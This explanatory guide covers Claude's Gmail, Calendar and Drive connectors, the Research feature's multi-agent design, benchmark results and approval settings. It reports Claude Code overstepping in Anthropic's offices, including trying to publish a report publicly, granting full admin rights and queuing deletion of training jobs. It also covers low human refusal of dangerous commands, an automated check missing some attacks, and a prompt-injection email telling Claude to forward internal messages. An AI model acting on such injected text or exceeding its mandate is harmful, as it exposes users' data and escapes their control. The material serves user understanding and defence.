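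A citation also can't show whether Claude missed something. If Claude had skipped Tom's email, it would have told Priya that her forecast was due on Friday and cited the meeting notes. The notes do say Friday, so checking the citation wouldn't have revealed the mistake. When Anthropic announced the feature in 2025, it said that citations let users "trust Claude is working from the most recent context", but citations to outdated and current documents look the same.

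Systems of this kind commonly miss some of the evidence. *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (Choubey, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on questions whose answers were spread across documents, meeting transcripts, chat messages and other company records, in a collection of 39,190 items. The best agents averaged only 32.96, mainly because they failed to find all the evidence and then reasoned from the part they had. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, but an answer based on partial evidence can still have accurate citations.

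A Google Doc can also change after Claude reads it. A link to the document opens the current version, so the passage Claude relied on may be gone. For an important question, it helps to ask Claude whether any later email or document changes the answer, and to check the dates on the sources it cites.

### How often models complete email tasks

*EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft, is the best recent test of this kind of work. It tested eight model configurations on 206 tasks in an artificial work account. Some tasks only required finding information, while others involved changes such as sorting emails into folders or creating events. The models had 46 tools and up to 15 rounds of tool calls per task. Automatic checks and a grading model evaluated the results.

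Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best but passed only 33.5% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 29.6%, and GPT-5.5, the newest model in the test, passed 27.7%. Sonnet 4.5 made 99.7% of its tool calls without an error. It usually failed tasks because its calls were valid but didn't accomplish what the user had asked for, such as when it retrieved the wrong emails or stopped too early.

The mailbox held only 65 messages, so its size can't explain these results. At 400 tokens each, the messages would take up 26,000 tokens and fit easily in a context window. Sonnet 4.5 passed 35.9% of the tasks in the category for reading email, but only one of the 12 for reading a calendar. It also did worse on tasks that involved more kinds of data, passing 37.7% of those that involved one kind, such as email alone, and 16.7% of those that involved three. Priya's request involves email, a calendar and files.

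GPT-5 failed 71 tasks without making any tool calls, while Sonnet 4.5 failed seven that way. When an answer about an email account has no citations, it's worth checking whether Claude searched the account.

The scores are probably too low, however, because the test had several flaws. In 54 tasks, the models lacked a tool they needed or had the wrong person's mailbox, yet Sonnet 4.5 passed 48.1% of these and only 28.3% of the others. It also passed only 11.8% of the tasks labeled basic, compared with 42.1% of those labeled intermediate. Both results suggest that the grading was unreliable, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that some automatic checks could reject correct answers because of their wording. They also ran each model only once and didn't compare the grades with human judgments.

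Even so, grading errors probably don't explain the whole gap. If half of Sonnet 4.5's 137 failures had really been successes, it would still have completed only about two-thirds of the tasks.

Current Claude models would probably do better. Singh and colleagues didn't test any of the several stronger models Anthropic has released since Sonnet 4.5, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 in September 2026.

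## How the Research feature searches and cites

Research divides a question among several agents, each with its own context window, and combines what they find into a report with citations. In an ordinary chat, one agent does all the searching, and everything it reads goes into a single context window. Research can cover broader questions, but it takes longer and uses many more tokens.

Most public information about how Research works comes from Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025. It describes the design at that time, which Anthropic tested with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a newer description, so the current version may work differently.

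### One question, several agents

Suppose Priya's company wants new payroll software and has received quotes by email from three vendors. She turns on Research and writes: "Compare the three payroll vendors that sent us quotes. Include price, reliability and common complaints."

A lead agent works out how complex the user's question is, which tools fit and how many other agents it needs, then saves its plan to memory outside its context window. In 2025 that window held 200,000 tokens, and the system cut off anything beyond that. With a saved plan, the lead agent can still check an hour's worth of reading against the user's question.

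The lead agent then creates subagents, which are further agents with their own instructions and tools. It gives each one an objective, an answer format, guidance on tools and sources, and the limits of its task. Priya didn't name the vendors, so the lead agent first has to identify them. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, a blog post about the design, quotes the lead agent's instructions for this, which are to do any quick initial investigation itself and then run subagents in parallel, typically three at a time. So the lead agent would probably search Gmail for the quotes and then assign one vendor to each subagent.

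The subagents work at the same time. Each one searches, judges the results, looks for gaps and adjusts its next query. It can call three or more tools at once. According to Anthropic, running subagents and tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% for complex questions.

A subagent returns only a condensed version of its findings. If each of Priya's three subagents reads 60,000 tokens of emails, reviews and outage reports and returns 1,000, the lead agent receives 3,000 tokens. If the lead agent read all the material itself, the 180,000 tokens would nearly fill its context window.

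The lead agent combines the findings and decides whether to search further. For example, if a subagent reports that a competitor has just bought one of the vendors, the lead agent can start another round to find out what will happen to existing customers. In the 2025 design, the lead agent had to wait for every subagent in a round to finish, so one slow search could delay the whole report. It also couldn't redirect a subagent partway through.

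When the lead agent has enough information, the system passes the report and the source documents to a citation agent, which finds the passages that support each claim and adds the citations. Priya then gets the finished report.

The citation agent therefore adds citations after the lead agent has written the report, largely from summaries. Suppose a vendor's email offers $9 per employee for the first year only, and the subagent reports "$9 per employee." Nothing in that summary would show the lead agent that the price is temporary. The citation agent has the original email and might detect the omission, but Anthropic describes its job as locating sources, not correcting the report, so it could easily cite the email for the incomplete price.

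Anthropic compares this loss of detail to a "game of telephone." It advises developers to let subagents save their full work to files and pass the lead agent references to those files, but doesn't say whether Research does this.

### How much searching a question gets

Anthropic found that agents were bad at judging how much effort a question deserved, so it wrote rules into their prompts:

| Type of question | Agents | Tool calls |
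| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple fact | 1 | 3–10 |
| Direct comparison | 2–4 subagents | 10–15 each |
| Complex research | More than 10 subagents, with clearly divided responsibilities | No number given |

Under these rules, Priya's comparison would take three subagents and 30 to 45 calls. But the rules are instructions to a model, not limits in the software, so a run can use more or fewer of either.

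For a question such as "When does our office lease end?", Research uses one agent and a few searches. An ordinary chat with the connectors turned on would do about the same, so Research is unlikely to add much.

### Whether several agents do better than one

On an internal research test, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 leading Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Claude Opus 4 working alone by 90.2%. This is a relative gain and not an accuracy rate. If Opus 4 alone had scored 40%, the team would have scored:

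40% × 1.902 = 76.1%

Anthropic didn't publish either score. If the maximum was 100%, the single agent can't have scored more than 52.6%, because a higher score would put the team's above 100%, so the test must have been hard for one agent. Anthropic's example is a request to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. A team can divide the list by company, while the single agent searched for one thing after another and failed.

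The result probably wouldn't carry over to questions that are harder to divide. Anthropic warns that multi-agent systems work poorly on tasks where all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another's results. Following one negotiation through 40 emails is such a task, because each message makes sense only in light of the earlier ones. A subagent given only ten of them could misunderstand what the two sides agreed to.

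The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain came from having several agents and how much from using more tokens. Anthropic's analysis of results on BrowseComp, a test of whether agents can find hard-to-locate information on the open web, suggests that tokens matter a great deal. Token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance, rising to 95% when the number of tool calls and the choice of model were included.

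Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on a problem. Willison, a software developer who had been skeptical of such systems, came to a similar view and called managing the 200,000-token limit the key benefit. On this account, subagents help by letting the system read more than fits in one context window, rather than through any special benefit of teamwork.

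The 80% figure is a correlation, so extra tokens don't guarantee a better answer. Anthropic also found that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4 helped more than doubling the older model's token budget did.

### What a run costs

In Anthropic's 2025 data, a single agent typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many.

For a rough idea of the cost, take a chat in which the model reads 8,000 tokens and writes 2,000. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives developers' prices for its most capable generally available model as $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. The chat costs:

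(8,000 × $8 + 2,000 × $40) / 1,000,000 = $0.144

With the same mix of reading and writing, a single agent would cost about $0.58 and a multi-agent run $2.16. A research run probably reads much more than it writes, which makes it cheaper. If reading made up 95% of its 150,000 tokens, it would cost $1.44. But a long run could use far more tokens than average.

People who use Research in the Claude app pay for a subscription instead. Anthropic's *Use research on Claude* says that Research counts toward the same usage limits as ordinary conversations but can reach them faster. If the 2025 ratio still holds, one Research question uses about as much of the allowance as 15 chats.

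By these ratios, a multi-agent system used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent, so Anthropic probably measured the 90.2% gain against a system that used far fewer tokens.

### What went wrong in early versions

Early agents sometimes created 50 subagents for a simple question. They also kept searching after they had enough information, searched for sources that didn't exist, and distracted one another with constant updates. Anthropic mainly used the effort rules to keep agents from creating too many subagents.

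Subagents also duplicated each other's work. The lead agent originally gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage." In one case, a subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others investigated supply chains in 2025. Anthropic changed this, and the lead agent now writes a detailed task description for each subagent, with an objective and clear boundaries.

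Human testers noticed that the agents consistently preferred content farms, websites that mass-produce pages to rank high in search results, over better sources that ranked lower, such as academic papers and personal blogs. Checking citations wouldn't have caught this, because a content farm can fully support the claim that cites it. Anthropic reports that adding guidance on source quality to the prompts helped. Priya should still expect some poor sources when she asks about payroll software, since many pages that compare business software exist to sell it.

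Some searches failed because the agents wrote long, specific queries that returned few results, so Anthropic instructed them to start with short, broad queries, see what was available, and then narrow the search. The same approach should help in Gmail.

Some agents used the wrong tool. An agent searching the web can't find information that exists only in the company's Slack messages. Anthropic told its agents to examine all their tools first and match them to the user's request. It also built an agent that tried out a badly described tool dozens of times and rewrote the description. Agents that used the new descriptions finished their tasks in 40% less time.

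Anthropic doesn't report how often each failure happened before or after these changes. Most of the remedies are prompt instructions, which make mistakes less likely but can't rule them out. The instructions can also have side effects. Anthropic found that small changes to the lead agent could unpredictably change how the subagents behaved.

### What has changed since 2025

Research became slower and more thorough within seven weeks of its launch. Anthropic's *Claude can now connect to your world* announced that Research could go through hundreds of internal and external sources. Most reports took five to 15 minutes, and complex ones up to 45. Research could also search any application the user had connected, in addition to the web and Google Workspace.

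On June 3, 2025, Anthropic extended Research to the Pro plan. Anthropic's support page now lists the feature for all the main paid plans and mentions no limit by country. Research works on the web and in Claude's desktop and phone apps. Free users still can't use it.

Anthropic has also tested ways to avoid the waiting problem. Its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes a lead agent that keeps working while its subagents run in the background. The subagents can message each other, and the lead agent can give them new instructions when they finish. Another setup is a team of five or ten agents that all see the whole question and exchange messages. Anthropic doesn't connect either test setup to Research.

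These tests are a more recent measure of how much adding agents helps. The table combines Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5 with BrowseComp scores collected by R&D World (2026) and Steel.dev, which tracks results on the test.

| Model | One agent | Several agents | Reduction in wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.7% | 86.6% | 12% |
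| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 5 (pre-release) | 90.5% | 93.6% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% | 92.2% | 19% |

The gains are only a few percentage points, far below the 90.2% gain in 2025, mostly because a single agent now answers nearly all the questions. Speed may be a better reason to use multiple agents. With ten agents, Claude Opus 5 was an estimated 5.9 times faster than one agent with a budget of 10 million tokens, though it cost more.

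The released version of Claude Opus 5 scored 90.8% with one agent. OpenRouter, which sells access to many developers' models, measured 89.0% in its own test in August 2026, with a 95% confidence range of 86.2% to 91.3%, which includes the first score. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest single-agent score on Steel.dev's list in October, at 91.5%.

BrowseComp no longer distinguishes the best models well. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic instead lists a score on *WANDR*, a test of wide and deep research in which agents must collect large amounts of structured information and support it with evidence. Under WANDR's more lenient scoring method, Fable 5.2 scored 82.1%, compared with 72.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 68.7% for Fable 5.1.

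Priya's results would probably be worse than the BrowseComp scores suggest. BrowseComp questions have short, checkable answers, while hers needs a report that weighs several considerations. In the test, Claude Opus 5 could also use up to 10 million tokens per question, 67 times as many as the multi-agent run in the cost example. BrowseComp covers only the public web, so it doesn't measure how well an agent searches an inbox.

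### Whether the cited pages support the claims

Tests of research agents measure factual accuracy and citation accuracy separately, because a report can accurately cite a page that is wrong, or make a true claim and cite a page that doesn't mention it. Anthropic used a model to grade each in its own tests, and also graded completeness, source quality and tool use. It published the criteria but not the scores.

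The best independent result for Claude comes from *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), which gave 100 PhD-level tasks to research agents and to ordinary models with search tools. The test checked whether each cited page supported the claim. Citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026).

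If 94% of citations support their claims, a report with 50 citations would have three that don't. But the test used Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a search tool, not the Research feature. Research could have done worse, because it relies on subagents' summaries, while a single model does both the searching and the writing. On the other hand, Research has a citation agent, and today's models are much better.

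Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research averaged 111 supported citations per report, far more than any other system, but a larger share of Perplexity's citations were supported.

The 2026 paper on reference hallucinations notes that these tests don't verify that the cited address exists. It found that commercial models and research agents fabricated 3–13% of the addresses they cited. A test that leaves out links it can't open therefore overstates accuracy. Research should be less prone to this, because its citation agent works from documents the system has already retrieved. Priya can also spot a dead link by clicking on it, which is much easier than noticing that a real page only half supports a claim.

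Results were less favorable on a newer test called DRACO. Perplexity, which sells its own research agent, built the test from 100 requests by real users in ten fields, with expert-written criteria for each. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports that the best system earned only 65% of the available points for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy, the two weakest areas. The 65% score doesn't mean that 35% of the citations were wrong. The criteria for medicine and law carried the heaviest penalties.

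DRACO's scores also depend on which model is the judge. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic notes that changing the judge can shift scores by 10 to 25 points while leaving the systems in the same order. Anthropic has run DRACO on its own models, but it used a different judge from Perplexity, so the two companies' results can't be compared.

Many citations fall between supporting a claim and failing to. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) handles this by giving each citation 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none. It then calculates the average and the share with full support. A report with seven fully supported claims, two partly supported and one unsupported has an average of:

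(7 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 1 × −1) / 10 = 0.6

Seventy percent of its cited claims are fully supported. When a sentence combines two facts, the source often supports only one. If Priya's report claims that a vendor "had two outages this year, fewer than its competitors" and cites the vendor's status page, the page can support only the number of outages.

Some sentences have no citation. *ReportBench* (2025) tests these by having several models vote on whether each statement is correct, because there is no source to compare it with. The recommendation at the end of Priya's report is likely to have no citation, because Claude would be drawing its own conclusion from the evidence. She would have to check the reasoning herself.

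None of these citation tests involved a private inbox. The tests on company records are a better guide to the parts of a Research report that draw on email, and in those tests agents often missed part of the evidence.

### Searching the web and a Google account together

Research works only with web search turned on, according to Anthropic's support page, but it doesn't always search a connected Google account. When it skips an internal source, Anthropic advises users to ask for that source directly, with a request such as "Pull relevant context from" followed by its name. If none of the citations in Priya's report lead to Gmail, Claude may have compared the vendors' public prices without opening the quotes in her email.

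A combined search lets Claude check one kind of source against the other. For example, a vendor might promise 99.99% uptime in an email, while its public status page shows a six-hour outage in March. The two sources can also differ when both are correct, since an emailed price may be a special offer to the user's company, or the price on the website may be newer. Anthropic hasn't explained how Claude decides between them, so it's safest to ask for both figures with their dates.

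A report that cites both web pages and emails is harder for other people to verify. If Priya forwards one to her manager, the manager can open the web pages but not Priya's emails. For any claim based on an email, the manager has to trust the report or ask Priya for the original message.

Private information can also leak through the searches. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) studies research agents that answer questions in several steps, using a company's private documents for some steps and the web for others. What an agent learns from a private document can end up in its next web query. The test measures what an outside observer can work out about the company from the text of those queries alone.

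Suppose Claude searches the web for "Acme Payroll $9 per employee 340 employees discount." That query contains the confidential offer and the size of Priya's company. Several queries that look harmless on their own can also expose confidential information when combined, which is why the name includes "mosaic." For example, one query might include the company's name and its payroll system, and another might include the same system and a planned switch in March. An observer who sees both could infer that Priya's company is about to change vendors.

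The private details that a web search can reveal depend on how the lead agent divides the work. A subagent told only to "find Acme Payroll's outages this year" can reveal nothing private beyond the vendor's name, but one that reads the quote before searching has the whole offer in its context window. Anthropic presents separate context windows as a way to handle more material, not as a privacy measure, and its 2025 description doesn't mention any check on outgoing queries.

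Priya can avoid most of this by splitting the job herself. She can run Research on the three vendors with her Google connectors switched off, then open an ordinary chat with web search off and have Claude compare the report with the quotes. She would have to name the vendors in her first request, and Claude couldn't search the web to answer new questions prompted by an email.

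## How Claude sends email and changes events and files

Claude's connection to Google was read-only at first, but Claude can now make changes in a user's account. In Gmail, it can send, reply to and forward email, create filters, apply labels, and move messages to the trash. In Calendar, it can create, change and delete events, set up recurring meetings, and respond to invitations. Anthropic's outdated documentation page for Gmail still described the connector as read-only in December 2026.

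Anthropic's connector directory entry *Google Drive* lists 11 tools, including `share_file`, `update_file`, `copy_file` and `trash_file`. Claude can also call `get_file_permissions` to check who has access to a file before sharing it.

Some of these tools have effects that last long after the conversation ends. A Gmail filter applies to every later email that matches it, so one call to `create_filter` can keep moving messages out of the inbox for months.

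### One reply, from request to sending

Suppose Priya learns that her forecast is now due on Monday and tells Claude, "Reply to Tom that he'll have it by then." Claude finds the thread with `search_threads`, reads it with `get_thread` and writes a reply. It can then save the reply with `create_draft` or send it with `reply`.

Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you* describes the slower route. When a user asks Claude to find someone's last email and draft a reply, Claude saves the draft in that thread and shows it to the user. The user can then send it from Gmail or tell Claude to send it.

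If Priya corrects a saved draft in Gmail and then tells Claude to send it, her correction might not be in the email that goes out. Neither Google nor Anthropic lists a tool for sending an existing draft, so Claude probably sends the text as a new reply. Google does list a `get_draft` tool, which Claude could use to read her changes first, but once she has the draft open in Gmail, it's simpler to send it from there.

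If Claude calls `reply` and needs Priya's approval, the software holds the call until she approves or denies it. She should check the recipients as well as the text. Tom's email began "Thanks all", so it went to several people, and a reply meant for him could go to everyone. Once she approves, Google sends the email from her address.

### When Claude asks first

When Claude gained the ability to send email, it asked for approval by default. Engadget found that Claude's settings had Gmail's read-only tools on "Always allow" and the tools that write or delete on "Needs approval". Users could change the setting for any tool, including to "Block", so they could let Claude label messages freely, require approval for replies, and block forwarding.

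On Team and Enterprise plans, an Owner decides whether members can turn approval off. The Owner can set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for the whole organization, and members can't override the choice. Anthropic gives the example of letting Claude search and summarize email but not send it, which an Owner can do by blocking only the sending tools.

The default for individuals changed in the fall of 2026. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) originally covered only Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. On October 22, Anthropic added that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans. In auto mode, an automated check reviews each action in place of the user. It allows safe actions, and when it blocks a risky one, Claude looks for another way to do the task.

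Until late October, Anthropic promised on its support page that, by default, Claude would need the user's explicit approval for every action. It now makes that promise only "outside Auto mode" and warns that the automated check can miss risky actions. Claude may therefore send an email without asking a Pro subscriber who has never changed a setting. It's unclear whether the new default has reached everyone, so users should check which mode they are in.

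Anthropic's Chrome extension and desktop app have a menu on the message box with three modes. In Manual mode, Claude asks before each action. Auto mode relies on the automated check. In Skip mode, Claude doesn't ask and nothing checks its actions. People who want to approve every email can choose Manual or, where the option is available, set the sending tools to "Always ask". If an organization requires approval, Claude has to ask in Auto mode too.

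Approval also requires someone to be there to give it. According to Anthropic's release notes, Claude Cowork, which handles longer office tasks, has been able to run scheduled tasks since July 2026 even when none of the user's devices are online. A weekly task that needs approval to send a report would presumably wait until the user returned, which gives people a reason to turn approval off.

Google's MCP servers can also prompt the user to confirm sensitive actions, such as sending email, modifying shared calendar events, and updating or trashing files. They do this through an MCP feature called form elicitation. The server responds to a tool call with a form, the application shows the form to the user, and the server acts only after it receives the user's answer. Google provides a second server address, with fewer tools, for applications that can't show forms. It tells people who add the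 Gmail server to Claude manually to use the main address, which suggests it expects Claude to show the forms.

These prompts seem to conflict with Auto mode. Anthropic says Claude can send email in that mode without the user's involvement, which would be impossible if Google asked for confirmation before every email. Google may have a different policy for Claude's own connector, or may ask less often than its general description implies. Until one of the companies explains this, it's safest to assume that only the settings in Claude will stop an email.

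### Which actions a user can undo

The tool lists show which of its actions Claude can undo. Users can easily undo some of the others in Google.

| Action | Can Claude reverse it? | What may remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sending, replying to or forwarding an email | No | The recipient has the message |
| Creating a Gmail filter | No, but the user can delete it in Gmail | Emails it has already sorted stay where they are |
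| Sharing a Drive file | No listed tool, but the user can remove access in Drive | Someone may have read or copied the file |
| Moving a Drive file to the trash | No listed tool, but the user can restore it from the trash | Nothing, if the user notices in time |
| Deleting a calendar event | Only by creating it again | Attendees may have seen a cancellation |
| Creating or changing an event | Yes | Attendees may have seen the first version |
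| Deleting a Gmail label | Only by creating it again and reapplying it | Claude may not know which messages had it |
| Trashing an email or marking it as spam | Yes, while Gmail still has it | Nothing |
| Adding a label | Yes | Nothing |

Anthropic's directory entry for Gmail lists no tool for taking an email out of the trash, while Google lists two. The entry's list is probably cut short, because it is alphabetical and ends at `unmark_message_spam`, and six of the seven Google tools missing from it come later in the alphabet.

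A filter can do more damage than the table suggests because its mistakes can go unnoticed, whereas a badly worded email tends to get a quick response. If Priya asks Claude to keep newsletters out of her inbox and the filter also catches a client's invoices, she can delete the filter in seconds, but she may not notice the missing invoices for weeks.

### Editing Docs, Sheets and Slides

Since October 6, 2026, Claude has been able to edit Google files through either the sidebar add-on or the Docs, Sheets and Slides connectors.

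Anthropic says the add-on can fix a sentence or restyle a heading in Docs without affecting the surrounding formatting. For larger rewrites, it can put suggestion cards in the sidebar. Each card highlights the passage it would change, and the user applies or dismisses it.

In Sheets, the add-on can write formulas, build pivot tables and charts, and add tabs. To clean messy data or join two tables, it can load a range of cells into Python and write the results back. Those results may be fixed values, which won't update when the original cells change. Clicking on a few of the new cells shows whether they contain formulas.

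In Slides, Claude builds new slides from the deck's own layouts and themes. It can then check its work for hard-to-read text and elements that overlap or run off the slide.

The add-on has its own approval setting. In the default mode, "Ask before edits", Claude shows each change as a card with a summary and waits for the user to approve it. In "Accept all edits", Claude completes the whole task without stopping. The default suits a small correction to a contract. One of Anthropic's examples is a budget report with a tab for each team and a summary chart. In the default mode, the user might need to approve dozens of cards for this report, and reading the summaries wouldn't verify the numbers. For a new file that nobody relies on yet, it makes sense to accept all the edits and review the finished report.

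To edit files live beside the chat, the user first turns on the relevant connector. To create a new file in their Google account, the user has to mention Google in the request. According to Anthropic, asking for a "Google Slides deck" creates one there, while asking for a "deck" produces a file to download.

The file opens in a pane if the user has Claude open in Chrome or has turned on the built-in browser in Claude Desktop. Otherwise the user can select "Open in Google" and watch the changes there. The pane and the connector need separate Google sign-ins. Someone with work and personal accounts could easily use a different account for each, so Claude points out a mismatch and offers to switch.

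Claude and the user can edit the same file at the same time. Claude re-reads the file before each change, which reduces conflicts but doesn't eliminate them, and Anthropic advises checking the result in a busy file. For example, if Claude writes in a summary that costs rose by 8%, a colleague might then correct the figure in the table below it to 6%. Claude will see the new figure the next time it reads the file, but it may have no reason to revise the finished summary.

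Slides has the most limits. Claude can't add charts to a presentation, and its edits may not appear live in the pane. In Docs, it can't see images, so it could rewrite a caption without knowing what the picture shows.

### Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT

Claude's rivals can do much of the same work. Gemini can rewrite and reformat text in Docs using information from Drive, Gmail, Google's chat application and the web, according to Franzen, and in Sheets it can build new spreadsheets and work through whole tasks in existing ones. People who use Gemini don't need to give a second company access to their Google account. Claude appeals mainly to people who already use it elsewhere, because they can bring material from their other connectors into a Google file.

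Microsoft's Copilot assistant carries out multi-step tasks inside Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, and Microsoft says this editing uses Anthropic's models. Anthropic also sells a version of Claude for the same three applications, so a company comparing the two may be comparing different software built around similar models.

Claude could send email through Microsoft's Outlook six weeks before it could through Gmail. According to Anthropic's release notes of July 7, 2026, a Microsoft administrator has to consent to the new permissions, and an administrator also has to turn on the new Outlook tools, before any member can use them. Many Gmail users, by contrast, had already granted permission to send when they connected their accounts.

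ChatGPT can also send email for a user, and TechRadar has published a writer's account of sending a message that way without opening Gmail.

### Objections in August 2026

When Anthropic announced that Claude could send email, it wrote on X that users "control when it needs your approval", and many of the people who replied were unhappy. One person wrote, in a reply quoted by TechRadar, that sending had never been the difficult part and that "the hard part is the apology email it sends next." Another worried about Claude "hallucinating me into exposing my cost or another client's IP" (intellectual property), and added that Claude could apologize but couldn't get the client back.

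The headlines probably added to the alarm. TechRadar and Schoon both led with the news that Claude could send email without permission, and explained further down that it asked for approval by default. Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails* took the default into account but still recommended testing the feature first and having Claude ask every time, because an invented detail in an unreviewed email could have severe consequences.

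Anthropic replied that Claude needs the user's approval by default. This was a good answer to people who thought Claude would send messages they had never seen, but a weaker one to the person worried about exposing costs, because a user can skim an email, miss the mistake and approve it. Since late October, approval has been the default only outside Auto mode.

### How often models get office tasks wrong

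These worries matter because models' mistakes are not rare. In Microsoft's EmailBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed most of the tasks even though nearly all its tool calls were valid, and grading flaws probably explain only some of the failures. A reply to the wrong person is also a valid call, so nothing in the software would stop it.

Even a much lower error rate adds up. Suppose Claude gets 95% of replies right and a user has it send 20 each working day. That makes 100 replies a week, and:

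100 × 5% = 5 with a mistake

If there are five mistakes a week, a user who catches four before sending would let one through, while a user who catches only one would let four through.

Models also sometimes do more than the user asked. Anthropic describes three cases from its own offices in which auto mode stopped Claude Code from overstepping in this way. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In another, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. In the third, Claude tried to shut down processes on about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress.

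The first two have equivalents in Google Drive. Claude might make a file available to anyone with the link if it couldn't share it with one person, or give someone permission to edit when the user only meant them to read. Whoever reviews a sharing request should check the level of access as well as the name.

Anthropic also measured how often this happened in sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. For each session, a model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

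The rate across all sessions must be far lower, since these were only the flagged ones. The comparison between the two modes is also weak evidence, because users chose their own mode, and those doing risky work may have preferred manual approval. But a person was approving actions in every manual session, and serious harm still occurred in some of them.

### Whether people read approval requests

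Programmers approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that people approve without reading. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

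Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's counts also show how often the two agreed:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If both the automated check and a person had reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. That is about half a percentage point more than the automated check would have stopped alone.

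People also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Frequent permission requests also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic found that 62% of users of Claude Code's command-line version had at some point bypassed permissions or told it not to ask again about shell commands.

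Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was making auto mode the default. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where destroying a database would not have harmed them, and people are probably more careful with their own work. But the 13.6% refusal rate is so low that approval would be a poor safeguard even if real users refused three times as often.

The automated check makes mistakes too. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions to find the check's weaknesses. The check missed 12% of the attacks at first, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Apollo designed these attacks to get past the check, so it should miss a smaller share of ordinary mistakes.

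None of these studies tested email, and the results probably don't fully apply to it. Anthropic built Claude Code's check to catch actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. It might stop Claude from forwarding a confidential contract to a stranger. But if Priya agreed a price of $9 with a client by phone and the email offers $8, only she can catch the mistake, because the check has no access to what was said on the call.

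She also has a better chance than the testers did. An email is in plain language, and she might approve five in a day rather than 50 in an hour. People seem to pay more attention when a request gives them something to judge. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. An email to a client is probably closer to a plan than to a routine command.

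Users tend to review approval requests less carefully as they accumulate, so it makes sense to save the requests for actions that are hard to reverse. A user could let Claude add labels and save drafts without asking, but have it always ask before it sends or forwards an email, shares a file or creates a filter. For an important email, it's safer still to have Claude save a draft that the user sends from Gmail, because the user then has to open the message before sending it.

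## How text in an email or document can misdirect Claude

Claude reads emails, invitations and documents that other people wrote, and it can mistake text in them for an instruction from the user. An attack that exploits this is called prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with a hidden instruction to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. The user asks only for a summary of the inbox, but if the attack works, Claude also forwards the messages.

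### Why a model can follow a stranger's instructions

When Priya asks Claude to summarize her inbox, software assembles the text that the model will read. This includes Anthropic's instructions, Priya's request and, after the first tool calls, the emails. The software labels each part, so the model has some evidence of who wrote what. But the model receives everything, including the labels, as one sequence of tokens. Anthropic trains the model to give Priya's request more weight than an email, but nothing in the model's design guarantees that it will.

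Older software had a similar problem. A website might build a database command that included whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor could type something that changed the command. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. Language models have no equivalent separation. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) says he coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with this database attack, known as SQL injection.

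Many instructions in emails are legitimate, so Claude can't ignore them all. If Priya tells Claude, "Do whatever Tom needs for the budget review," it has to find Tom's instructions and follow them. It must judge which instructions serve the user's request, and it can get this wrong.

An attacker needs only Priya's address to email her, send her an invitation or share a file with her. The attacker doesn't have to choose a victim, because the same email sent to a thousand inboxes could affect every agent that summarizes it. Gmail's spam filter gives some protection, since Claude's email search leaves out spam by default.

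### Three conditions for stealing data

According to Willison, an attacker can use an agent to steal data when the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can send information out. Untrusted content is any text that an attacker could have written. Taking away any one of the three prevents the theft. An inbox is private and strangers can write to it, so the Gmail connector always meets the first two conditions. The risk of theft therefore depends mainly on the ways data can get out:

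| Setup | Private data | Untrusted content | Ways to send data out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read-only connector alone | Yes | Emails, invitations and shared files | No tool for it, but a link in Claude's answer could carry data |
| Read-only connector with web access | Yes | The same, plus web pages | Search queries and requests for web pages |
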